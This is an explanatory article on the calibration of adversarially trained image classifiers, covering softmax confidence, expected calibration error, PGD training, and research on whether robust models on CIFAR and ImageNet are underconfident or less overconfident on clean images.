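# Underconfidence of adversarially trained image classifiers on clean images

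## Confidence, calibration and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list and gives a probability for that choice. Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool by training it on images that an algorithm has altered to mislead it. Networks trained this way usually give lower probabilities for their predictions on unaltered images than conventionally trained networks do, and often lower than their accuracy warrants. Some researchers consider this a harm, while others consider it an improvement because conventional networks have a reputation for overconfidence.

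### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, class $k$ receives the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Its confidence is the probability of that class, which is the largest of the $p_k$.

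If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Adding 5 to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the common factor cancels. Doubling every logit, to 4, 2 and 0, raises the confidence to 0.87 but leaves the predicted class the same. Confidence therefore depends on the differences between logits, especially the logit gap, which is the difference between the two highest. Two networks can predict the same class for every image in a test set and still differ widely in confidence. With ten classes, confidence cannot fall below 0.1.

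### Measuring calibration

Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that a confidence of 0.9 goes with a 90% chance of being right. Where the two do agree, the network is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The condition covers only the predicted class. A stricter version would ask the same of the probabilities for all the other classes.

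In theory, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, pushes a network towards calibration. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a model that minimises cross-entropy over unlimited data is perfectly calibrated. Real training sets are finite and networks overfit them, so calibration needs to be measured.

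The measurement starts by sorting test images into bins by confidence, say from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin $B_m$ one computes the share of correct predictions, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots the first against the second. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal; points above it show underconfidence, and points below it overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by how many of the $n$ images each of the $M$ bins holds:

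$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a network classifies 100 images. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.6 and gets 48 of those right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.9 and gets 38 right.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
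| Second | 40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| All | 100 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Accuracy is 86%, mean confidence is 72% and the ECE is 14 percentage points, all of it due to underconfidence. The reliability diagram would have one point at confidence 0.6, which lies 20 percentage points above the diagonal, and one at 0.9, which lies 5 percentage points above it. It would not show that the first point represents more images than the second, a limitation that Guo and colleagues note.

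Underconfidence can lead to unnecessary human checks. Suppose an operator accepts a 75% chance of a correct answer and sends every image with confidence below 0.75 to a human checker. If the network classifies 60 images with 80% accuracy but gives each a confidence below 0.75, the checker receives all 60, even though their accuracy meets the operator's standard. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes this problem in general terms as needless intervention by experts. Overconfidence lets wrong predictions escape the check, which is usually worse.

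In the example, the ECE equals the difference between accuracy and mean confidence because the model is underconfident in both bins. If only 24 of the 40 images in the second bin were classified correctly, overall accuracy would be 72%, exactly the mean confidence, but the ECE would rise to 24 points, with 12 from underconfidence in the first bin and 12 from overconfidence in the second. Because the formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, ECE measures the size of the error but not whether a model is underconfident or overconfident, as *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) also observes.

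ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins holding equal numbers of images and warn that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. A difference of one percentage point between two papers means little, unlike a difference of ten or more.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Small changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence against such changes into an optimisation problem with two nested parts:

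$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr].$$

Here $x$ is an image drawn with its label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\theta$ are the network's weights and $L$ is the loss. The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. Ordinary training is the special case $\varepsilon = 0$.

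No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\bigr).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value in the image would raise the loss. PGD moves each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value outside the budget back within it.

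On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. A colour value that starts at 100 can therefore move between 92 and 108. PGD begins at a random point in that range, say 103. If the gradient is positive each time, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it stays. PGD changes all 3,072 colour values of the image in this way at the same time. After the seventh step, the training algorithm computes the loss on the perturbed image with its original, correct label and adjusts the weights to lower it. Each weight update therefore takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

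This method trains the network on perturbed images instead of clean ones. The loss never directly encourages high confidence on clean images, so the network's confidence on them is a by-product of training on perturbed images.

The size of the budget depends on the norm used to measure it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, adopted two budgets that were already standard for CIFAR-10. With colour values rescaled to between 0 and 1, they are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the first budget allows every value to move by 8 levels out of 255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the second allows an attacker to shift one value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2 levels each. The budgets describe different threats,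 and training against each produces a different model.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. This includes no perturbation at all, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps.

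The same network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, whereas its architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues explain the loss of accuracy geometrically. A standard network needs a decision boundary that separates the training images as points, but a robust one needs a more complicated boundary that keeps a whole cube around each image on the correct side. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting a single class for every image, although the same networks became accurate with ordinary training. Larger networks and more data narrow the gap. In the 2021 edition of RobustBench, the leading ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10, which had extra training data, reached 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues still found that every highly robust model in their collection was noticeably less accurate than standard models on clean images.

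A robust model makes more mistakes on clean images than its standard counterpart, so if it is calibrated, it should also be less confident. When accuracy falls from 95.2% to 87.3%, mean confidence should fall by about eight points too, and only a larger drop needs further explanation.

### How far standard networks are overconfident

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. The current debate starts from a 2017 study in which Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old design with five layers, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design that dominated image recognition at the time. They tested both on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. LeNet's mean confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its mean confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet.

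Guo and colleagues' explanation is that late in training, once the network classifies nearly all training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence in those classifications. It then overfits the loss without overfitting the classification. On CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose. Deeper and wider networks had higher expected calibration error (ECE), as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these factors cause the miscalibration.

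Their own figures show much milder miscalibration on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most work on robust classifiers. The ResNet had an ECE of 4.6%, and LeNet had 3.02%. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so this ResNet was overconfident by at most 4.6 percentage points on average. A training method that lowers confidence therefore doesn't have to lower it much before the classifier becomes underconfident.

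Later work supports the finding for convolutional networks, which include ResNets. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained one such network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They sorted the test images into ten groups by the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy in every group on all three datasets. The excess was generally largest among the images that were easiest to attack, although the easiest group to attack on ImageNet was fairly well calibrated.

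The belief that modern networks are generally overconfident has not held up. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found that more accurate networks no longer tended to be badly calibrated. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use convolutions, were among the best calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were *under*confident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with 0.038. Hekler and colleagues tested six models on ImageNet and did not isolate a cause, which could be the architecture, the pretraining data or the regularisation. Adversarial training did not cause any of this underconfidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still cites Guo and colleagues for overconfidence in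 modern networks "including transformers", although Guo and colleagues tested no transformers.

The older finding is still a fair baseline for the robust classifiers that Croce and colleagues had collected by 2021, because they were all variants of ResNet, the kind of network that Guo and colleagues studied. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt would need a different baseline, since its standard counterpart may already be underconfident.

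Guo and colleagues also proposed temperature scaling, which became the usual fix for miscalibration. It divides all logits by a single positive number $T$, chosen on held-out images after training. A $T$ below 1 raises confidence, and a $T$ above 1 lowers it. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

### Two readings of lower confidence

Lowering an overconfident model's confidence improves its calibration until its mean confidence equals its accuracy. Lowering it further makes calibration worse. Both readings of adversarial training are consistent with this, but they differ on where robust models' confidence ends up relative to their accuracy.

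On one reading, adversarially trained classifiers' confidence on clean images falls well below their accuracy. Croce and colleagues call most of the ℓ∞ models in their collection "significantly underconfident", with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 21%, compared with 4% for a standard model. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also treats some loss of calibration on clean images as known, but the loss was slight with the small perturbation budgets it used. ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.9% to 4.0% for RLAT, one of the training methods it compared.

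Lower confidence can also be seen as a benefit, because confident mistakes do harm. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust models with conventionally trained counterparts and described the robust models' lower confidence as a benefit, including on clean images. *Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that plain adversarial training makes predictions on clean images less overconfident and better calibrated than standard training does. Grabinski and colleagues, however, say that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean data. They measure overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong predictions alone, which can fall while the gap between overall confidence and accuracy widens.

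## The view that adversarial training makes classifiers underconfident and worse calibrated

The main evidence for this view comes from RobustBench. Along with its ranking, Croce and colleagues published a collection of downloadable models, which let them compare other properties, including calibration.

### The RobustBench calibration study

The 2021 collection held 39 robust models for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ category. All are ResNets or WideResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer), and their clean accuracy ranges from 79.8% to 92.2%. They otherwise differ considerably. For example, some were trained with extra images, and others came from work on reducing the computation that adversarial training requires. The standard model in the comparison is a WideResNet with 94.8% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

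Croce and colleagues evaluated the models as their creators had published them. The study therefore describes the robust classifiers that people could download in 2021, but it does not isolate the effect of the training method. They computed the ECE using code from an earlier calibration study, with its default of 15 equal-width bins.

Before any rescaling, the ℓ∞ models have an average ECE of 21%, compared with about 4% for the standard model. A model by Pang and colleagues has the highest ECE, at 70%, but excluding it would lower the average only to about 20%, assuming the average includes all 39 models.

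ECE measures the size of miscalibration but not its direction, so these figures alone do not show underconfidence. Croce and colleagues also looked for the temperature $T$ that gave each model its lowest ECE, trying every value from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and the reciprocal of each. For most of the robust models the best $T$ was below 1, which indicates underconfidence. The only overconfident models were the standard one and one by Ding and colleagues, which was trained to maximise the margin.

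To see why a best temperature below 1 points to underconfidence, write the confidence after rescaling as

$$\hat{p}(T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)/T}},$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit. No difference $z_{\max}-z_j$ is negative, so lowering $T$ shrinks the terms for the other classes and raises the confidence on every image. Accuracy stays the same. Now suppose that a model is overconfident in every bin. Its ECE is then simply its mean confidence minus its accuracy. A temperature below 1 would raise the mean confidence and so make the ECE larger. A model whose ECE is lowest at a $T$ below 1 must therefore be underconfident over at least part of the confidence range, and correcting that must gain more than it costs elsewhere.

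The earlier image with logits 2, 1 and 0 has a confidence of 0.67. If the network is right on 87% of such images, the best temperature is 0.5, which raises the confidence to 0.87. If it is right on only half of them, the best temperature is about 2.1.

The temperature argument shows the direction of the miscalibration but not its size, and a model that is underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others could also have a $T$ slightly below 1. The published accuracies allow a second check that does not involve temperature. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, confidence in an overconfident bin can exceed accuracy by at most the bin's share of wrong predictions. Overconfidence can therefore add at most the model's error rate to its ECE. The least accurate of the 39 models misclassifies 20.2% of clean images, so overconfidence alone could not produce an average ECE of 21%.

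Pang's model is even more clearly underconfident. It is 85.1% accurate, so overconfidence can account for at most 15 of its 70 points of calibration error, and underconfidence must account for at least 55. If underconfidence accounts for all 70, the model's mean confidence is about 15%, on a dataset where the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

The 39 models average about 87% clean accuracy. If nearly all of the 21 points are underconfidence, the models' mean confidence is close to 66%. The standard model's mean confidence is at most 99%. On these numbers, confidence fell by roughly 30 points and accuracy by 8.

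Croce and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 17 models in the collection that were trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Most were underconfident too, and most had a higher ECE than the standard model's 3.71%, although one had an ECE of 1.41%.

### Reliability diagrams of single models

Reliability diagrams show the confidence levels at which a classifier is miscalibrated, which an average over many models does not. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) drew such diagrams in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. The paper is mainly about why robust classifiers can be used to generate images, and the calibration results are in an appendix.

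They compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same WideResNet architecture: a standard one, an adversarially trained one and one trained with their own method, JEAT. For each classifier they made one diagram from clean test images and one from images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which changes colour values by the full budget of 8/255 in a single step. Each diagram has 20 bins and marks the difference between accuracy and confidence in red. A histogram underneath shows how many images each bin holds. Vertical lines on the histogram mark the overall accuracy and the mean confidence, which show whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident on average.

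The standard classifier was overconfident on clean images and much more overconfident under attack, where its ECE reached 49.63%. The adversarially trained classifier was underconfident on clean images and did not become markedly overconfident under attack.

Zhu and colleagues had some reason to emphasize that fault, since they present JEAT as better calibrated than both alternatives. They also observe that most of these classifiers' predictions have a confidence above 0.8, so their robust model was probably less underconfident than the RobustBench average.

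Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found the same pattern incidentally. They were trying to produce training sets that would make a network robust without adversarial training, and used an adversarially trained network as a baseline. The baseline had three convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of only 58.1% on CIFAR-10 after training with a budget of 8/255, yet its confidence was still lower than its accuracy. Underconfidence is therefore not limited to large networks or to the elaborate training recipes at the top of a leaderboard.

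Tsilivis and colleagues saw the adversarially trained network's lower confidence as a good sign. The networks they trained on the altered datasets were extremely confident on nearly every test image, but their apparent robustness vanished under a stronger set of attacks. The comparison supports the claim that adversarially trained networks are underconfident, but not the claim that underconfidence is harmful.

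### Later measurements on CIFAR and ImageNet

The clearest later evidence on direction comes from *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, which introduces a signed version of ECE. It leaves out the absolute value, so that underconfident and overconfident bins offset each other. With the usual weights, the sum reduces to

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}.$$

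The result does not depend on the bins, so changing their number would not change it. However, the measure cannot detect miscalibration when a model's overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out.

For 15 adversarially trained models, apparently the CIFAR-10 group, the signed values on clean images range from −0.01 to 0.39 and average 0.19. For eight others, apparently trained on ImageNet, they range from −0.01 to 0.19 and average about 0.12. Only one model in each group has a negative value. Most of the reliability curves lie above the diagonal, which is consistent with positive values meaning underconfidence. The average gap of 19 points on CIFAR-10 is also close to the 21% that Croce and colleagues found. The newer study appears to have used RobustBench models as well, so the agreement is better evidence that the measurement is sound than that the result holds for robust models outside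 that collection.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an average ECE of 4.0% for ResNets with the usual ImageNet training, and averages of 8.5% and 10.3% for ResNets trained with two newer, non-adversarial recipes. The robust models' 12-point gap on ImageNet is much larger than 4.0% but only slightly larger than 10.3%. Changing the non-adversarial training recipe can therefore shift calibration on ImageNet by about half as much as that gap.

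Results on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied attacks that change a model's confidence without changing its predicted class, and they measured ECE before the attacks. They tested three WideResNets from the top of the RobustBench ranking. They also trained and tested a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, each with and without PGD-based adversarial training.

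| Model on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | ECE on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading RobustBench models | 62–69% | 13.7–19.0% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 88.1% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 79.0% | 3.5% |
| Vision Transformer, standard | 93.5% | 6.4% |
| Vision Transformer, adversarially trained | 88.6% | 6.6% |

The leaderboard models are again badly calibrated. Obadinma and colleagues do not say in which direction, but they also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov error, which adds up the signed differences between confidence and accuracy along the confidence scale and takes the running total that is largest in magnitude. This error is close to the ECE only when nearly all the miscalibration is in the same direction. For two of the three models, the two metrics are almost equal (0.137 and 0.137 for one, 0.189 and 0.190 for the other), so each of these models is either underconfident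 or overconfident across almost the whole confidence scale. Underconfidence is much more likely, because the same two research groups also supplied CIFAR-10 models to the RobustBench collection, where models were generally underconfident.

The other rows in the table are evidence against the claim that adversarial training generally worsens calibration. Adversarial training lowered the ECE of the ResNet-50 and left that of the Vision Transformer almost unchanged. These are the only comparisons in the table where both models have the same architecture and come from the same researchers, so they isolate the effect of adversarial training better than the leaderboard models do. The evidence that robust models are badly calibrated is strongest for published models built to score well on robustness.

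### What low confidence costs

Underconfidence is harmful when a confidence threshold determines what happens to a prediction, for example when an operator sends low-confidence images to a human checker. Zhu and colleagues describe the underconfident classifier's mistakes as false negatives. They suggest using confidence to decide whether to accept a result or run the recognition again.

If a ten-class model matched the RobustBench averages, with 87 of 100 images classified correctly and a mean confidence of 66%, a user who accepted only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 would reject at least 17 correct ones. No confidence can be lower than 0.1, so at most 70 predictions can reach 0.9 without pushing the mean above 66%. The user would reject at least 30 predictions, of which at most 13 could be wrong. A calibrated model with the same accuracy could keep nearly all of its correct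 predictions.

People who see the confidence score may react similarly, even without a fixed threshold. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which people relied more on an AI system when it gave high confidence scores. This suggests that a robust model with needlessly low scores loses some of the trust its accuracy deserves, though the studies did not test that.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* attributes the problem to adversarial training itself, which it says works mainly on overconfident cases, turning wrong predictions into right ones, and neglects underconfident cases. It proposes training on images altered so that the network still picks the right class but with very little confidence. In one example, a standard ResNet-50 recognises a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence, and after the alteration it still gives the correct breed, but with 2.3%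 confidence.

Poor calibration harms users who treat the confidence score as the probability that a prediction is correct. Anyone with enough labelled images can instead set the confidence threshold by the accuracy measured at each confidence level, or rescale the logits. In the RobustBench study, rescaling removed much of the calibration gap between robust and standard models, but not all of it. Croce and colleagues therefore recommend also addressing calibration during robust training. Obadinma and colleagues consider the leaderboard models they tested unsuitable for any task that depends on calibrated confidence.

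## The view that adversarial training reduces overconfidence and improves calibration

Researchers who welcome the lower confidence of robust models worry mainly about confident mistakes. A standard network can misclassify an image and still give its answer a probability near 1, so the user gets no warning. Adversarial examples often cause such mistakes, so training on them penalises high confidence in wrong answers.

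### Robust models and their standard counterparts

The largest study supporting this view is by Grabinski and colleagues, who took 71 robust models from the ℓ∞ ranking of RobustBench. To compare models of the same design, they trained each architecture again without adversarial training or any other robustness method. Croce and colleagues had compared their ℓ∞ models with a single standard one. Grabinski and colleagues' pairs still differ in other ways. For example, some of the robust models had extra training data, but none of the standard CIFAR models did.

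They tested the models on clean images and on images altered by two attacks. PGD follows the network's gradients. The Square Attack doesn't need access to the network's weights and makes random changes, within a budget, until the predicted class changes. Most of the robust models were trained on PGD or a similar attack, so the Square Attack tests how they handle unfamiliar perturbations.

For Grabinski and colleagues, a reliable classifier is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. They therefore define overconfidence $o$ and underconfidence $u$ separately for wrong and right predictions:

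$$o = \mathbb{E}[\hat{P} \mid \hat{Y} \neq Y], \qquad u = \mathbb{E}[1-\hat{P} \mid \hat{Y} = Y].$$

The first quantity is confidence on errors. The second is the average amount by which confidence in correct predictions falls short of 1. Ideally both would be zero. Weighted by how often the model is wrong and right, they give the difference between mean confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = o\,\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}\neq Y) - u\,\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y).$$

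Their summary measure is the ECE. On CIFAR-10, its mean and standard deviation across models were as follows.

| Images | ECE of standard models | ECE of robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.15 |
| PGD | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.27 ± 0.17 |
| Square Attack | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.14 |

On these figures, adversarial training cuts the calibration error on clean images by more than two thirds, from 0.67 to 0.19. Croce and colleagues found a similar error for robust models (0.21) but only about 0.04 for standard models, so the 0.67 is disputed.

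Robust models were also less confident in their errors, on both clean and attacked images. Grabinski and colleagues plotted each model's mean confidence in its wrong predictions against its mean confidence in its correct ones. Standard CIFAR-10 models were highly confident in both, while robust models were generally less confident in both. Grabinski and colleagues nevertheless judge the robust models' balance between right and wrong predictions to be favourable. They also found signs that the choice of activation function and pooling method affects this balance.

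Four CIFAR-10 models had unusually low confidence, whether they were right or wrong. They came from two designs, each trained with and without adversarial training. One design, by Pang and colleagues, normalises the network's features and the weights of its last layer. Its robust version had an ECE of 70% in the RobustBench study. The standard version is unusually unconfident too, so much of the robust version's low confidence probably comes from the design. This makes it a poor example of what adversarial training does to calibration.

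### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Low confidence on errors is useful to someone who applies the same threshold, say 0.9, to every model, because fewer wrong predictions are likely to pass. But someone who can choose a threshold for each model needs wrong predictions to have lower confidence than correct ones, whatever the model's overall confidence.

Grabinski and colleagues tested this with ROC curves. For every confidence threshold, an ROC curve plots the share of correct predictions above the threshold against the share of wrong ones. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An area of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

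On clean images, the average curves of standard and robust models were very similar. Under PGD attacks, only the robust models could still distinguish their correct predictions from their incorrect ones. Two of the CIFAR-10 comparisons show how large this difference was.

| Model | Area, clean | Area, PGD | Area, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
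| PreActResNet-18, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

An area under the ROC curve of 0.09 is much worse than chance. It means that if we pick one correct and one wrong prediction of the standard PreActResNet-18 at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence about 91% of the time. A user who trusted the most confident predictions under attack would mostly be relying on wrong ones.

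On clean images, however, both standard models had slightly larger areas than their robust counterparts. The standard model was also the best at this task on clean ImageNet images. Adversarial training lowered confidence in errors but didn't make them easier to pick out, because it also lowered confidence in correct predictions. An operator who sends the tenth of clean images with the lowest confidence to a human checker would gain nothing from the robust model's lower scores.

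Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated than standard ones, "especially on clean data", and write that these models "are consistently less over-confident". They suspect that robust models overfit the kind of attack used in training, because standard models detected errors caused by the Square Attack almost as well as robust models did, or even better. Their case for using robust models in safety-critical applications therefore rests on the models' low confidence when they are wrong, not on better calibration in general.

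### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The calibration advantage almost disappears on CIFAR-100, where the mean ECE on clean images was 0.31 for standard models and 0.30 for robust ones. This difference is negligible given standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.17. Robust models were, however, less confident when they were wrong.

Grabinski and colleagues consider ECE unreliable on this dataset because accuracy was low, between about 57% and 70% on clean images. Their reasoning is most convincing under PGD, where standard models are nearly always wrong. With almost no correct predictions, ECE is essentially the mean confidence on errors, and a model can score well by assigning low confidence to every prediction. But they give this warning for accuracies below 50%, so it is a weaker reason to discount the clean-image result.

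On ImageNet, the robust models were less confident in their errors and had a lower ECE than the standard baseline. Only five robust models were available, with clean accuracies from 52.5% to 68.4%, and Grabinski and colleagues decline to generalise from them. *Beyond Accuracy* later compared adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard counterparts and found that calibration error tended to rise with adversarial training. The paper treats the earlier result as evidence about ResNets, so the improvement may not carry over to other architectures.

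### Uncertainty in robust models' outputs

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, looked at all the class probabilities instead of only the largest. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when one class receives all the probability and highest when every class receives the same share. With natural logarithms, the maximum for ten classes is about 2.3. The three-class example with logits 2, 1 and 0 has an entropy of 0.83. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.44.

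Wu and colleagues compared a standard and a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained the robust network using ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The standard network had low entropy on images it classified correctly, but its entropy on misclassified images was spread fairly evenly from low to high, so some of its mistakes were very confident. The robust network tended to have high entropy on its mistakes. Wu and colleagues infer from this that its confident predictions are likely to be right.

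They then gave both networks images from CIFAR-100, most of whose classes do not occur in CIFAR-10. The robust network's entropy was high on average, whereas the standard network's was low. This is their clearest evidence in favor of lower confidence, because a network has no correct answer to give for a class it has never seen and should spread its probability widely.

The robust network also had high average entropy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its outputs changed little when PGD perturbed the images. The standard network had low entropy on both clean and perturbed images, but the perturbations drastically shifted its probabilities between classes. Wu and colleagues conclude that a robust network should not learn to imitate a standard network's confident outputs on clean images, although some earlier methods required this. Their method replaces the usual training label, which gives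 the true class a probability of 1, with one that leaves some probability for similar classes. With this change, the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell only from 82.5% to 82.4%, and its robust accuracy rose from 48.8% to 50.4%.

Wu and colleagues describe robust models as well calibrated, but their entropy histograms are not enough to show this because they do not compare confidence with accuracy. A network can assign low confidence to its mistakes and also far too little confidence to its correct predictions.

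### Calibration during training

*Soften to Defend* tracks the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-18 during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Training ran for 200 epochs, and the learning rate dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The paper uses the resulting ECE curves to argue that plain adversarial training improves calibration on clean images.

This is the most direct support for the view, because it concerns ECE on clean images and a simple training method. It is also hard to reconcile with the RobustBench average of 21%. The length of training may explain the difference. *Soften to Defend* found that the network's confidence in both correct and wrong predictions rose during training. If an adversarially trained network starts out underconfident, this rise would bring its mean confidence closer to its accuracy.

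Further training worsened performance under attack. The table compares the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy to the final checkpoint.

| Plain adversarial training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Robust accuracy, 20 steps of PGD | 50.7% | 41.4% |
| ECE, 10 steps of PGD | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| ECE, Square Attack | 0.07 | 0.39 |

The fall in robust accuracy is known as robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on perturbed training images while getting worse on perturbed test images. The network's calibration under attack worsened at the same time. *Soften to Defend* proposes softer labels as a remedy. These lowered the final ECE under PGD to 0.10, but the paper describes the resulting model as "still not well-calibrated".

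### Easily attacked images and overconfidence

Another argument starts from Qin and colleagues' finding that standard networks are generally most overconfident on the images that are easiest to attack. The decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted class changes, plausibly links the two properties. An image that a tiny perturbation can push into another class lies close to this boundary, so a network should be unsure about it, but standard networks are often confident about such images.

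Qin and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary in the ℓ2 norm. Their networks were a ResNet-29 with 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 with 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 with 77.7% on ImageNet. On the images that were hardest to attack, confidence closely matched accuracy, with an ECE close to zero. When they trained the same network several times from different starting points, the predicted probabilities varied much more for easily attacked images than for hard-to-attack ones.

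If fragile images cause much of the overconfidence, making a network more robust might also improve its calibration. Adversarial training is meant to move the decision boundary away from the training images, which should leave fewer images in the region where standard networks are most overconfident.

Qin and colleagues compared different images within one standard network, not a standard network with a robust one, so their finding does not establish that step. Images near the decision boundary may be unusual or ambiguous, which could make them both easy to attack and hard to classify. Adversarial training also lowers confidence on images that are hard to attack. Standard networks are already well calibrated on those images, so any large drop in confidence would cause underconfidence.

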